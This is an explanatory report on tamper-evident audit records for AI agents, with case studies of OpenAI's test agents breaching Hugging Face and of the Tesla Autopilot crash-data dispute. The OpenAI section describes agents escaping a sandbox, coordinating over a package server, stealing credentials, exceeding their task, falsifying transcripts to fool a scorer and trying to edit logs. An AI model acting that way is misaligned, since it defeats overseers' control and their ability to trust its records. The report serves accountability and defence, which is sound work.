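| Times | When each of these happened, and when software recorded it | The order of events |

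Software often shortens a long history or selects a few documents before it calls the model, so the claim file may contain a complaint that was missing from the model's input.

The record should include the monitor's score and the threshold in force at the time, as well as whether it raised an alarm. If staff change the threshold later, an investigator will need both numbers to see how close the claim came to raising an alarm. What the bank did needs a separate entry from what the agent ordered, because the bank may reject a payment or make it twice after a retry.

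Empty fields cause trouble too. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) states the rule in a section heading, "Absence is not a negative claim". If the record has no entry for disputes, the claim may have been undisputed, or the software may never have checked. When the software checks and finds no dispute, it should write "checked at 14:02, no flag set".

The insurer needs such entries for every step, including the letter to the repairer, because even a perfect record of the payment would leave out the action that put the claim in doubt.

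### Facts and later explanations

Suppose a manager asks the agent after the loss why it wrote to the repairer, and it answers that the estimate looked too high. That answer is new output, which the model produced from whatever text it had when the manager asked. A note that a staff member writes a week later has a similar weakness. Both may help an investigator, but each should go in a new entry with its own date and author, not in the original record.

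Reasoning that the model wrote before the payment is better evidence, because the record can show that the reasoning existed at the time, though not that it led to the payment.

The same caution applies to numbers in a log. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format with fields for the agent's confidence and its estimate of the risk. In an example payment of £500, the confidence is 0.97. An investigator can accept that the software recorded 0.97, but would need test results to know how often the agent is right when it reports that figure.

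### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits show. Real systems use SHA-256, which nobody can work out by hand, so this example uses a toy fingerprint. Multiply the previous fingerprint by 37, add the amount in the entry, divide by 997 and keep the remainder:

Fₙ = (37 × Fₙ₋₁ + amount) mod 997, with F₀ = 0

Suppose that the repair estimate had risen to $7,200, which should have sent the claim to a person, and the agent paid $4,800 anyway.

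| Entry | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair estimate: $7,200 | 0 | 221 |
| 2 | Payment allowed: $4,800 | 221 | 16 |
| 3 | Payment sent: $4,800 | 16 | 407 |

For entry 2, 37 × 221 + 4,800 = 12,977, which is 13 × 997 with 16 left over.

Someone now changes the estimate in entry 1 to $4,800 to hide the mistake. An investigator recalculates entry 1's fingerprint and gets 812, but entry 2 still holds 221, so the investigator knows the entries no longer match.

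The toy would be useless in practice because it ignores the wording and gives estimates of $6,203 and $7,200 the same fingerprint. SHA-256 has neither weakness. The software has to write the fields in a fixed order before hashing, or the same record could give two different fingerprints.

### What the chain misses

The edit showed only because the person who made it left entries 2 and 3 alone. An insurer that holds the whole chain can recalculate them, producing a chain with fingerprints 812, 946 and 919 that is as consistent as the old one. The insurer could also drop entry 1 and rebuild the other two. Removing the latest entries is easier still. The documentation of the open-source project *arcaeon ledger* warns that the rest of the chain then passes the check without any recalculation.

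The open-source package *halo-record* comes with a statement that a chain held by the operator can show integrity, meaning that the entries fit together as written, but not completeness, meaning that nothing is missing. Even the evidence of integrity is only as strong as the investigator's reason to think that nobody rebuilt the chain.

An accurate log can also contain false information. In the burst-pipe claim, the agent misread the date of the damage, and a chain would have preserved the wrong date unchanged. It would also preserve false details from a forged invoice. Keeping the original letter or photograph lets an investigator check whether the agent read it correctly, but not whether what the letter says is true.

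### Signatures, witnesses and timestamps

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key signed a record. If a hacker alters the insurer's log without the key, the signatures no longer match. Once the insurer has handed over a signed record, it can't easily deny having written it. But signatures don't stop the insurer from rewriting its own chain, since it can sign the new version with the same key.

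Rewriting the chain undetected gets much harder with a witness, someone outside the operator's control who regularly stores the number of entries and the latest fingerprint but never sees the contents. Suppose the witness stored "3 entries, 407" on Monday evening. By Friday the chain has 50 entries, and an investigator recalculates the first three fingerprints to check whether the third is still 407. The rebuilt chain gives 919, so the investigator knows somebody changed it after Monday.

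The operator can rewrite anything recorded since the witness last stored its two numbers. If the witness stores them once a day, in the evening, an insurer that notices a bad payment at noon has until then to change the record. Sending the numbers to the witness before each large payment goes out would be better. The claimant must also have reason to trust the witness. According to Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, a witness that the vendor runs itself proves nothing to the customer.

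A trusted timestamp shows the latest time a record could have been written. The insurer's software sends the record's hash to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token containing the hash and the time. If the token is dated 14:04, the record existed by then but may be older. To establish the earliest time it could have been written, the software can include an earlier token in the record. A record that contains a token from 14:00 and has its own from 14:04 must have been written between those times.

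Timestamps alone don't stop the insurer from obtaining tokens for two records of the same check, one marked "allowed" and one marked "refused", and later producing whichever suits it. A witness that accepts only one chain from the insurer prevents this.

### Who writes the entries

All these methods protect an entry only after it has been written. If the agent writes its own log, it can leave things out, so the recorder should be separate software that the agent can't change. For example, the insurer could route every tool call through a gateway that records the call before passing it on. Sharif allows an agent to keep its own log if no outside authority has vouched for the agent's identity, but recommends an independent recorder once an authority has done so.

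Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter records. The recorder may be independent of the agent, but the insurer usually runs the gateway too, and the insurer does have an incentive to omit or alter records. The recorder therefore needs an outside witness.

Neither would reveal a payment that bypassed the gateway, because the chain would have no record of it and the witness's count would still match the chain. To find such a payment, someone has to compare the chain with the bank's own list. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) include this kind of comparison in the design they describe in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. Each service that an agent uses records the request it received, and a shared identifier lets an auditor match that record with the agent's. They acknowledge that the design can't help if a service refuses to keep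 records or if all the parties collude.

In the insurer's case, the bank's records make missing payments fairly easy to find, though missing letters are harder. The mail server may have a copy, but the insurer probably runs that server too, and the repairer may have deleted its copy.

### Two drafts and a software package

The two drafts below are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. An Internet-Draft expires within six months unless its author renews it.

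Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, builds on an existing IETF standard. SCITT stands for "Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust", and its general design became a proposed standard in June 2026 as Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*. Emirdag's version of April 2026 applies it to agents as follows:

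1. The operator's software records a consequential action, such as a payment, removes sensitive fields and signs the record.
2. It sends the record to an independent custodian.
3. The custodian checks the signature, the link to the previous record and the sequence number, which has to be exactly one higher than the last.
4. The custodian adds the record to a log from which nobody may delete anything, and returns a signed receipt with the sequence number, the fingerprint and the time.

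The custodian acts as a witness that checks every record instead of visiting now and then.

| | Sharif, August 2026 | Emirdag, April 2026 | *halo-record* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A log format | A record format with rules for a custodian | Working software with an open format |
| Who writes the entries | The agent or, preferably, separate software | The operator's software | A recorder inside the agent's program, or adapters that read other logs |
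| What remains of the input | A hash, if the operator adds one | A hash, and a summary if wanted | A hash and a redacted summary |
| Outside evidence | Recommended for some uses | Always, from the custodian | A witness, if the operator arranges one |

Emirdag's design gives the best protection against later rewriting, but its sequence numbers can't reveal every missing record. Emirdag treats a gap in the sequence as evidence that someone suppressed a record, which is right if the record already had a number. If the software never recorded the payment, it never assigned a number, so the sequence has no gap.

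The timing rules require the operator to submit a record within 300 seconds of capturing it, but they don't limit the delay between the action and the capture. The insurer could capture a record of Monday's payment on Friday and still comply. Emirdag does require separate times for the action and the capture, so an investigator could see the delay if the insurer entered both honestly.

Sharif's August version labels each record as written before, during or after the action, so that readers can tell a real check from one that somebody wrote up later. For AI systems that EU law classes as high-risk, Sharif requires a record of the authorisation before any payment and another of the outcome after it.

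However, the label is only a statement by the recorder, and it can easily be wrong. In Sharif's own example, a record with the label for "before the action" also gives the call's duration, 145 milliseconds, which nobody could know until the call had ended. The insurer could prove the order by getting a timestamp for the authorisation before it releases the payment. An investigator would then compare the timestamp token with the time on the bank's record. Sharif estimates that a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters for an insurance payment.

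Neither draft would be enough to support a claim that a system was within its validated limits. Sharif's draft recommends recording a hash of the configuration at the start of each session. Emirdag's asks only for the names and versions of the model and its framework, which could stay the same after an edit to the agent's instructions. Neither format has a dedicated field for monitor readings or test results, so an operator who adopts one would have to add them.

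*halo-record* is the easiest to try because it needs only one line of code around an existing agent. Its author, Brian Kuan, told Help Net Security in August that most users were still engineers and security researchers testing it. He plans to fund the work by selling a witness service, which gives him a commercial reason to stress the need for one. Still, the three-entry example shows the need is real.

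Neither draft is an adopted standard. Sharif's is an individual submission that expires on 19 February 2027 unless renewed. Its header lists "Standards Track", the status its author hopes for. Emirdag submitted a second version on 12 October 2026. In November, the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page listed it among 39 related documents, separately from the working group's own. More than a dozen of the 39 propose records of what AI agents do.

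In May 2026, Kühlewind (2026), in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, requested an IETF meeting to form a working group on common audit records for agents. The request was marked "declined" on 6 July. Kühlewind and Birkholz published a new version of their design in September, so the effort continues, but an insurer that needs records now will have to choose a format that may not last. It can limit the risk by keeping the original data so it can convert them to another format later.

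### Storage, privacy and secrets

Text costs little to store. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 records a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year, if the records contain hashes in place of the text. If the insurer's agent takes 12 steps on each of 50,000 claims a year, and the model receives 80 kilobytes of text (roughly 13,000 words) at each step, the complete inputs come to 48 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Photographs, video and sensor data from a driverless car need far more space.

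Personal data are a bigger problem. A claim file may contain bank details, photographs of a bedroom or a letter about an illness. Under the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their personal data, with exceptions such as when the data are needed for legal claims. But if the insurer deletes an entry from a hash chain, the hash stored in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

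Sharif's solution is a "tombstone", a marker that replaces the deleted entry and keeps its old hash, so that the next entry still has a hash to match. But the old hash doesn't cover the marker's text, so an insurer could erase an embarrassing refusal and give privacy as the reason, and the chain would still pass the check. It would be safer to log each deletion as a new entry, with a reference to the person's request, before the witness next stores its numbers.

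Emirdag calculates the chain from a hash of each record's contents, so the links can be checked without the contents. But the operator's signature covers the contents too, so if they were deleted, an investigator would have to rely on the custodian's receipt instead. Emirdag forbids deleting records from the log, however, and leaves erasure requests to the custodian.

Both drafts avoid much of the problem by keeping raw personal data out of the log, and *halo-record* does the same with redacted summaries. According to its documentation, secrets and personal data stay out "by construction", but Help Net Security reports that the redaction looks for common patterns. This can catch a card number but could easily miss a sentence about someone's medical operation.

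Hashes can reveal information too, because someone can guess the original data and check whether its hash matches. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a hash, but an eight-digit policy number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash and check them all within minutes. The insurer can prevent this by adding a long random number, called a salt, to the data before hashing and storing the salt with the original data. If the insurer later deletes both, it is practically impossible to link the remaining hash to the customer by guessing.

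Emirdag warns that even a log without any contents could let an observer infer how often an agent acts and when, which would interest an insurer's competitors. The complete inputs may also contain trade secrets, such as the agent's instructions or the prices the insurer has agreed with repairers. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting sensitive material so that only a particular auditor can read it.

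### Keeping the content

A hash lets an investigator confirm that a document is the original, but only if somebody can produce the document. If the insurer keeps only hashes, an investigator can't replay the decision, see whether the insurance claim was disputed or count similar ones among the tests. Keeping only hashes protects privacy, but the insurer loses most of its evidence about the third part of the claim.

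The insurer should save its own copy of each input and output as they pass through its gateway, because the provider may delete its copy long before a dispute begins. The provider decides how long to keep that copy, within its contract and the law, so the insurer should also check the retention terms for the exact service it uses. Text that the provider adds, or memory that it stores, may never pass through the gateway, and the insurer would have to arrange separately for the provider to keep these.

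The insurer also has to decide how long to keep its own copy. Sharif recommends at least 12 months for high-risk systems, while Emirdag has labels for retention periods of up to seven years. The law may set the minimum, but the insurer should also consider how long after a payment someone could still bring a claim.

The insurer can keep the hashes in the chain and the content in a separate store, encrypted with a different key for each customer. To erase a customer's data, the insurer destroys that customer's key, which makes every copy unreadable and leaves the chain intact. An outside custodian could hold a second encrypted copy, without being able to read it, in case the insurer loses its own.

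The insurer could still destroy a key to hide unfavorable evidence. The chain would show that a record had existed, and when, but the investigator couldn't read the record. For high-value or disputed payments, the insurer could give a copy of the key to an independent party, which would release or destroy it only under rules agreed in advance.

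## What two investigations could reconstruct

Two cases show how much of the operator's claim investigators can check after something goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In April 2019, a Tesla running Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that controls speed and steering, struck and killed a young woman in Florida. Her family's lawyers then spent years looking for the car's recording of the crash.

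### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI described the events in a technical report in August 2026. It had been running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran the agents in closed environments meant to keep them off the internet. From 8 July, agents got past those controls through a flaw in the server that supplied their software packages. They also used that server to leave messages for one another. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about their tasks and found login credentials that its users had exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its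 own agents on 20 July.

The two companies made that connection by comparing records. On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, but nothing in the alert pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in on its systems. Its investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account. Neither company could have invented both halves of that match, so it is better evidence of which system acted than either company's logs alone. The audit design by Kühlewind and Birkholz relies on the same kind of comparison.

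OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were already exchanging messages through the package server, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. On 5 July, staff found signs that somebody had gained administrator access to the server. They took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. An operator in this position has a good record of its alarms, but the record is evidence against it. It would have to show that its repairs had restored the isolation, yet the agents were on the internet again within a day or so of the restart.

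### What Hugging Face could see

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of its reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions ran from the early hours of 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July, averaging nearly three a minute. The company recovered them from logs on a code sandbox that the agents had used, and matched them with logs from its own platform. It did much of the detection and analysis with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The total includes only the actions that the company could recover, so it doesn't by itself show how many are missing.

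A raw count also makes the attack look more effective than it was. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Every destructive command the agents sent to cloud services included a setting that makes the service simulate the command instead of carrying it out. An investigator who counted destructive commands without noticing this setting would report damage that never happened. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, adds that the responders had to work through events full of the agents' monologues and test code that resembled rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder.

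Hugging Face wrote of "the agent", in the singular. Researchers who later examined OpenAI's records counted about 700.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an independent research organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's report. They spent two days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI then invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

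On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. Those transcripts could show how the attack worked, but not how many agents saw the message board without joining the attack, because the search would tend to miss those agents. After the investigators pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had, selected by whether the agent had used the main board. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used it and that about 700 of those had joined the attack. On the third visit, they also learned that a recurring word in the messages, which they had taken for a phase of a project, was the name of an agent coordinating much of the work.

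The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators it couldn't reconstruct those within the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated the times themselves and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day the attack began, but may not be accurate enough to show whether an agent acted just before or just after another agent posted a request. An investigator would need to know that order to decide whether the first agent was responding to the request.

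To estimate what was missing, Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of it. The second figure is lower because most transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, and an unknown share broke off early. With a sample of 100, if they had found 91 of the messages, for example, the true share could be anywhere from about 84% to 96%. The method is still a good one because the board and the transcripts were separate records, so the investigators could use each to find gaps in the other. They couldn't use it to find messages that agents exchanged elsewhere, though they think these were a small minority.

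The agents had also falsified some of the records. They wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to make the transcripts show something else. The investigators found at least 96 transcripts, over 7% of the set, with entries that didn't match what had happened. These entries were all small, obvious tests. The true number is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases the investigators knew about, and careful falsifications would be harder to spot.

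Only a small part of each of these transcripts was false, so the falsification probably has little effect on the overall account. It matters more for a single decision, because an investigator has to know whether the entry for that decision is false. A hash chain wouldn't have helped, since it would have preserved the false entries along with the true ones. The logs of the service that received a command are a better check, as long as the agents couldn't alter those too. Investigators need to be careful even with those logs in this incident, because agents gained administrator access to part of Hugging Face's systems.

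The copy of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI made it on 20 July, and by 19 July agents had gained administrator access to the machines that ran the board. The investigators saw agents try to edit or delete messages, but didn't see any succeed. They think it unlikely that agents changed the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out. A copy made before agents gained that access would have avoided this doubt, but OpenAI didn't yet know that it needed one.

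The record before 6 July is much thinner. OpenAI replaced the package server that day, and the new one started with an empty board. OpenAI says it preserved the old server's storage, but Wijk and colleagues saw only one transcript from before the change. They relied on OpenAI's assurance that the missing period contained no critical steps.

The investigators also couldn't query the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out experiments that might have shown how often the model behaves this way, or whether it would still have attacked without seeing the other agents' messages. OpenAI kept the model in restricted storage, so someone could still run them later in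 a properly closed environment.

### Reading a billion words

Wijk and colleagues had too much evidence to read most of it themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years to read full time. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided for free.

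The investigators call these agents "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data behind a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent in the incident had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check in six days.

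GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. The investigators didn't notice it lying in its analysis, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. Using another company's model would have removed this conflict of interest, but OpenAI might have been unwilling to send its transcripts to a competitor. The ordinary errors would presumably have remained.

These problems affect some findings more than others. Ordinary software can count the messages on a board, and a person can read a quoted passage to confirm that it exists. But the claim that the passage is typical of a thousand transcripts depends on how the AI agents searched them. When the investigators used a random sample, the reader can at least work out the margin of error. In 30 transcripts chosen at random, 9 agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the coordinating agent, which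 puts the share in the whole set between about 15% and 49%.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for each dataset. They took no payment, and they state that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, but a claimant's lawyer would certainly raise it.

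### What the agents were trying to do

The reconstructions agree on most of what happened but differ on why. In the account quoted by Schneier, Hugging Face concluded that the agents wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. These explanations suggest different precautions. Keeping the solutions off Hugging Face might have removed the reason for the attack if the agents wanted the solutions, but it might have made little difference if they wanted to understand the scorer.

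Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, so their account of the motive probably has better support. But written reasoning doesn't prove what caused an action, and here AI agents had selected and summarised most of the passages.

It is also not entirely clear what the agents had permission to do. OpenAI instructed each agent to use one particular flaw and no other. But on the message board, agents received assignments from other agents and may have taken these for instructions. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some cases. An investigator can show that an assignment reached an agent, but can't easily show that the agent thought the assignment gave it permission. Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway, so confusion about permission can't explain every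 agent's participation.

The situation also differed from the one OpenAI thought it had set up. ExploitGym's developers estimate that they unintentionally made 30% to 40% of its targets impossible to break into with the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents with impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led them to the package server and the message board. An operator reconstructing an incident should therefore check whether the task was possible, as well as what the agent did.

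### A crash on the wrong kind of road

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on the evening of 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving his Model S with Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he had bent down to look for a dropped phone when the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The two had been standing beside a parked truck where the road ended.

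Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, which asked the court to reject their claims without a jury trial. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court largely refused. It held that a reasonable jury could find Autopilot defective because drivers could switch it on outside its operational design domain (ODD), on roads it was not designed to handle, such as the two-lane surface street where the crash happened. The plaintiffs' other main theory, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), was that the car did too little to make sure its driver was paying attention.

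An investigator can find out what kind of road the car was on without the car's data, by looking at a map or visiting Key Largo, even years after the crash. The plaintiffs therefore had a simple argument that the situation was outside Autopilot's limits. They used it to challenge the design, objecting that Tesla had let Autopilot operate on such a road at all.

Tesla's main defence was that McGee was entirely to blame, because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to stay in control whether or not Autopilot is on. In effect, this makes an attentive driver one of the conditions for using the system safely. That condition wasn't met either, so the argument supports Tesla's view of who was responsible but doesn't show that the car was operating within its limits.

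### The recording that Tesla said it didn't have

The dispute over data was about a "collision snapshot", which showed what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Its history comes from court records and interviews collected for the Washington Post by Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*:

- Immediately after the crash, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers, which sent back a confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas normally do.
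- About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer and the unit behind its centre screen to a Tesla service centre. A technician told him that the data was corrupted. The technician later testified that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it.
- Tesla told the plaintiffs for years that it didn't have the snapshot. In 2024, their lawyers retrieved both units from the Florida Highway Patrol, which had kept them.
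- Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' side refused, because starting it would set off automatic processes, possibly including a software update, that could destroy the snapshot.
- A hacker known as greentheonly searched a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

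Tesla then told the court that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. A member of its Autopilot team had testified that somebody at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the central database. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless a second copy survived somewhere else.

According to an April 2025 order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025), Tesla says it indexes each snapshot by the identifier of the Autopilot computer that sent it, then by a trip identifier, and can search by either one. The data and the index both existed, but by its own account Tesla still couldn't find the recording. An operator should therefore test retrieval as well as storage. The insurer could pick an old payment at random every few months and check whether its staff can produce the complete record. Discovering a failure this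 way would be embarrassing, but it would cost much less than discovering it during a lawsuit.

The server's confirmation served roughly the same purpose as a receipt from an outside custodian. It was evidence against Tesla, but Tesla couldn't alter it because it was stored on a computer in police custody. Nobody had planned this, and the confirmation would have been useless if the car had deleted it properly.

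Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" that Tesla had failed to produce the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering the data. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" and denied any impropriety. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers still believes the failure to produce it was intentional.

### One recording, two readings

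Tesla said it would never have wanted to hide the snapshot, because the snapshot helped its case. Smith thought it showed that McGee had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that it showed that the car failed to warn its driver that the road was ending.

In the video made from the snapshot, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It then plans a path straight through the truck. At a steady 62 mph, or 91 feet per second, the car would cover 170 feet in 1.9 seconds and 116 feet in 1.3. That left very little time for a driver relying on a warning, even if the car had given one at once. A driver watching the road might have seen the signs and reflectors at the end of the road much earlier. The snapshot records what the car detected and planned, but it doesn't settle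 what the driver or the car should have done.

In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and awarded about $243 million, including punitive damages. Marquette Law School takes the verdict as a sign that the jury accepted the plaintiffs' theories of what was wrong with the design. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the missing data probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Tesla discussed the dispute at length in its request for a new trial and called it irrelevant. The award does not show how much of it reflects the road, the driver monitoring or the data.

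Tesla called the verdict wrong and cited "substantial errors of law and irregularities at trial". In February 2026, Bloom refused to overturn it, writing that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla also argues that a pre-trial agreement caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting reversal. In September, the plaintiffs' side argued that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot misled the driver about its safety and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). On 9 November, Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict and blaming the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash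 Verdict*).

### Which parts of the claim the records support

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's agents | Tesla's Autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Limits stated and tested beforehand | Clear instructions for each task, but OpenAI had not accepted the research model for any public use | A known type of road that Autopilot was not designed for; the snapshot contains no test results |
| The tested system acted | Both models identified, but no accepted version to compare them with | The car's own computer survived; matching its software to a tested version would take Tesla's records |
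| The situation was inside the limits | No: some tasks were impossible, and agents meant to work alone were in contact | No: wrong type of road and an inattentive driver |
| Every action was inside the limits | No, according to both companies' records | Detections and planned path recorded, but the parties dispute what they mean |
| Others can trust the record | Partly: two companies' records match, but some activity is missing and some entries are false | Largely: the plaintiffs recovered the data from a computer outside Tesla's control |

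Reconstructing the crash took far less data than reconstructing the break-in. A few seconds of recording covered what the car did, and everybody could see the road. OpenAI had more than a thousand long transcripts, but the investigators still couldn't be sure that every entry was true, and they couldn't agree with Hugging Face about the motive.

In both cases, the evidence showed that a system had left its limits, which is easier than showing that it stayed within them. One reliable record of an agent running code on Hugging Face's servers is enough to prove that the agent left its limits. Suppose OpenAI wanted to clear one of the roughly 500 agents that used the message board without joining the attack. If the agent's transcript contains 90% of its actions and the missing ones are a random selection, a single forbidden action has a 10% chance of being missing. The chance that three forbidden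 actions are all missing is 0.1%. A long attack would therefore almost certainly show up in the transcript, but one forbidden command might not. The real gaps, however, weren't random. Some came from container resets, which erased a stretch of recent activity, so three consecutive actions could have disappeared together.

A snapshot like Tesla's is better suited to clearing a system, because it covers a short period in detail. If the same crash had happened on a road Autopilot was designed for, and Tesla had been able to find the recording, it might have helped Tesla show that the car had behaved as it did in testing.

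## What law and regulation require, and who has to prove what

In both investigations, the company behind the system had decided what to record and how long to keep it. Laws are starting to take some of those decisions away from companies, and they go furthest for self-driving vehicles.

### New UN rules for automated driving

In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can go on sale. The other text, a Global Technical Regulation, also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

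The vote did not make either text binding. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to governments as a draft on 30 July. It will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. UN News expected this to take roughly one month, which conflicts with the six months in the UN's notice. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US vehicle safety regulator NHTSA, explains that each country decides through its own process whether to put the Global Technical Regulation into national law. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States almost certainly won't.

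Sidley's account of the draft Global Technical Regulation describes five duties for the manufacturer:

- It describes the operational design domain (ODD), including geographic limits, types of road, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users.
- It writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk within that domain.
- It runs a safety management system, a set of company procedures covering the vehicle's whole life, and has it audited.
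- It monitors the vehicles in use, and investigates and reports safety problems to the authorities.
- It equips each vehicle with a data storage system for automated driving, known as DSSAD.

The rules set few numerical limits. A system must drive at least as safely as a "competent and careful human driver", but no figure defines that level. A session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, notes that the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer therefore writes its own limits and argues that its own tests support them. This gives an investigator a dated document to compare with what happened in a crash, which most operators of AI agents could not produce. However, the document's reliability depends on how well the authority reviewed it.

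### What the car has to record

An expert group moved the recording rules from a guidance document into an annex of each text, according to UNECE's *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*. Under UNECE's *DSSAD guidance document*, the car stores two kinds of data. The first is a list of timestamped events, such as someone switching the system on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, and the car falling back on a safe response. The second is a continuous recording of the car's movements and sensor information around a trigger such as a collision.

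UNECE's *ADS* (2026), an April correction to the draft, would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 97 metres in seven seconds. The tracking site GlobalAutoRegs reports that the forum amended the recording specifications again before the June vote, so the seven-second figure needs checking against the final annex.

If the driverless taxi from the earlier example had a collision, the record would help show whether it was within each of its limits, though more for some limits than for others.

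| Limit | What the record offers | What the investigator still needs |
|---|---|---|
| One named town | The car's location, if the car stored it | A map with the boundary |
| Speed limit of up to 50 km/h | Images that may show a sign | The legal limit on that street |
| No more than light rain | Images and sensor data | The rate of rainfall, from a weather station |
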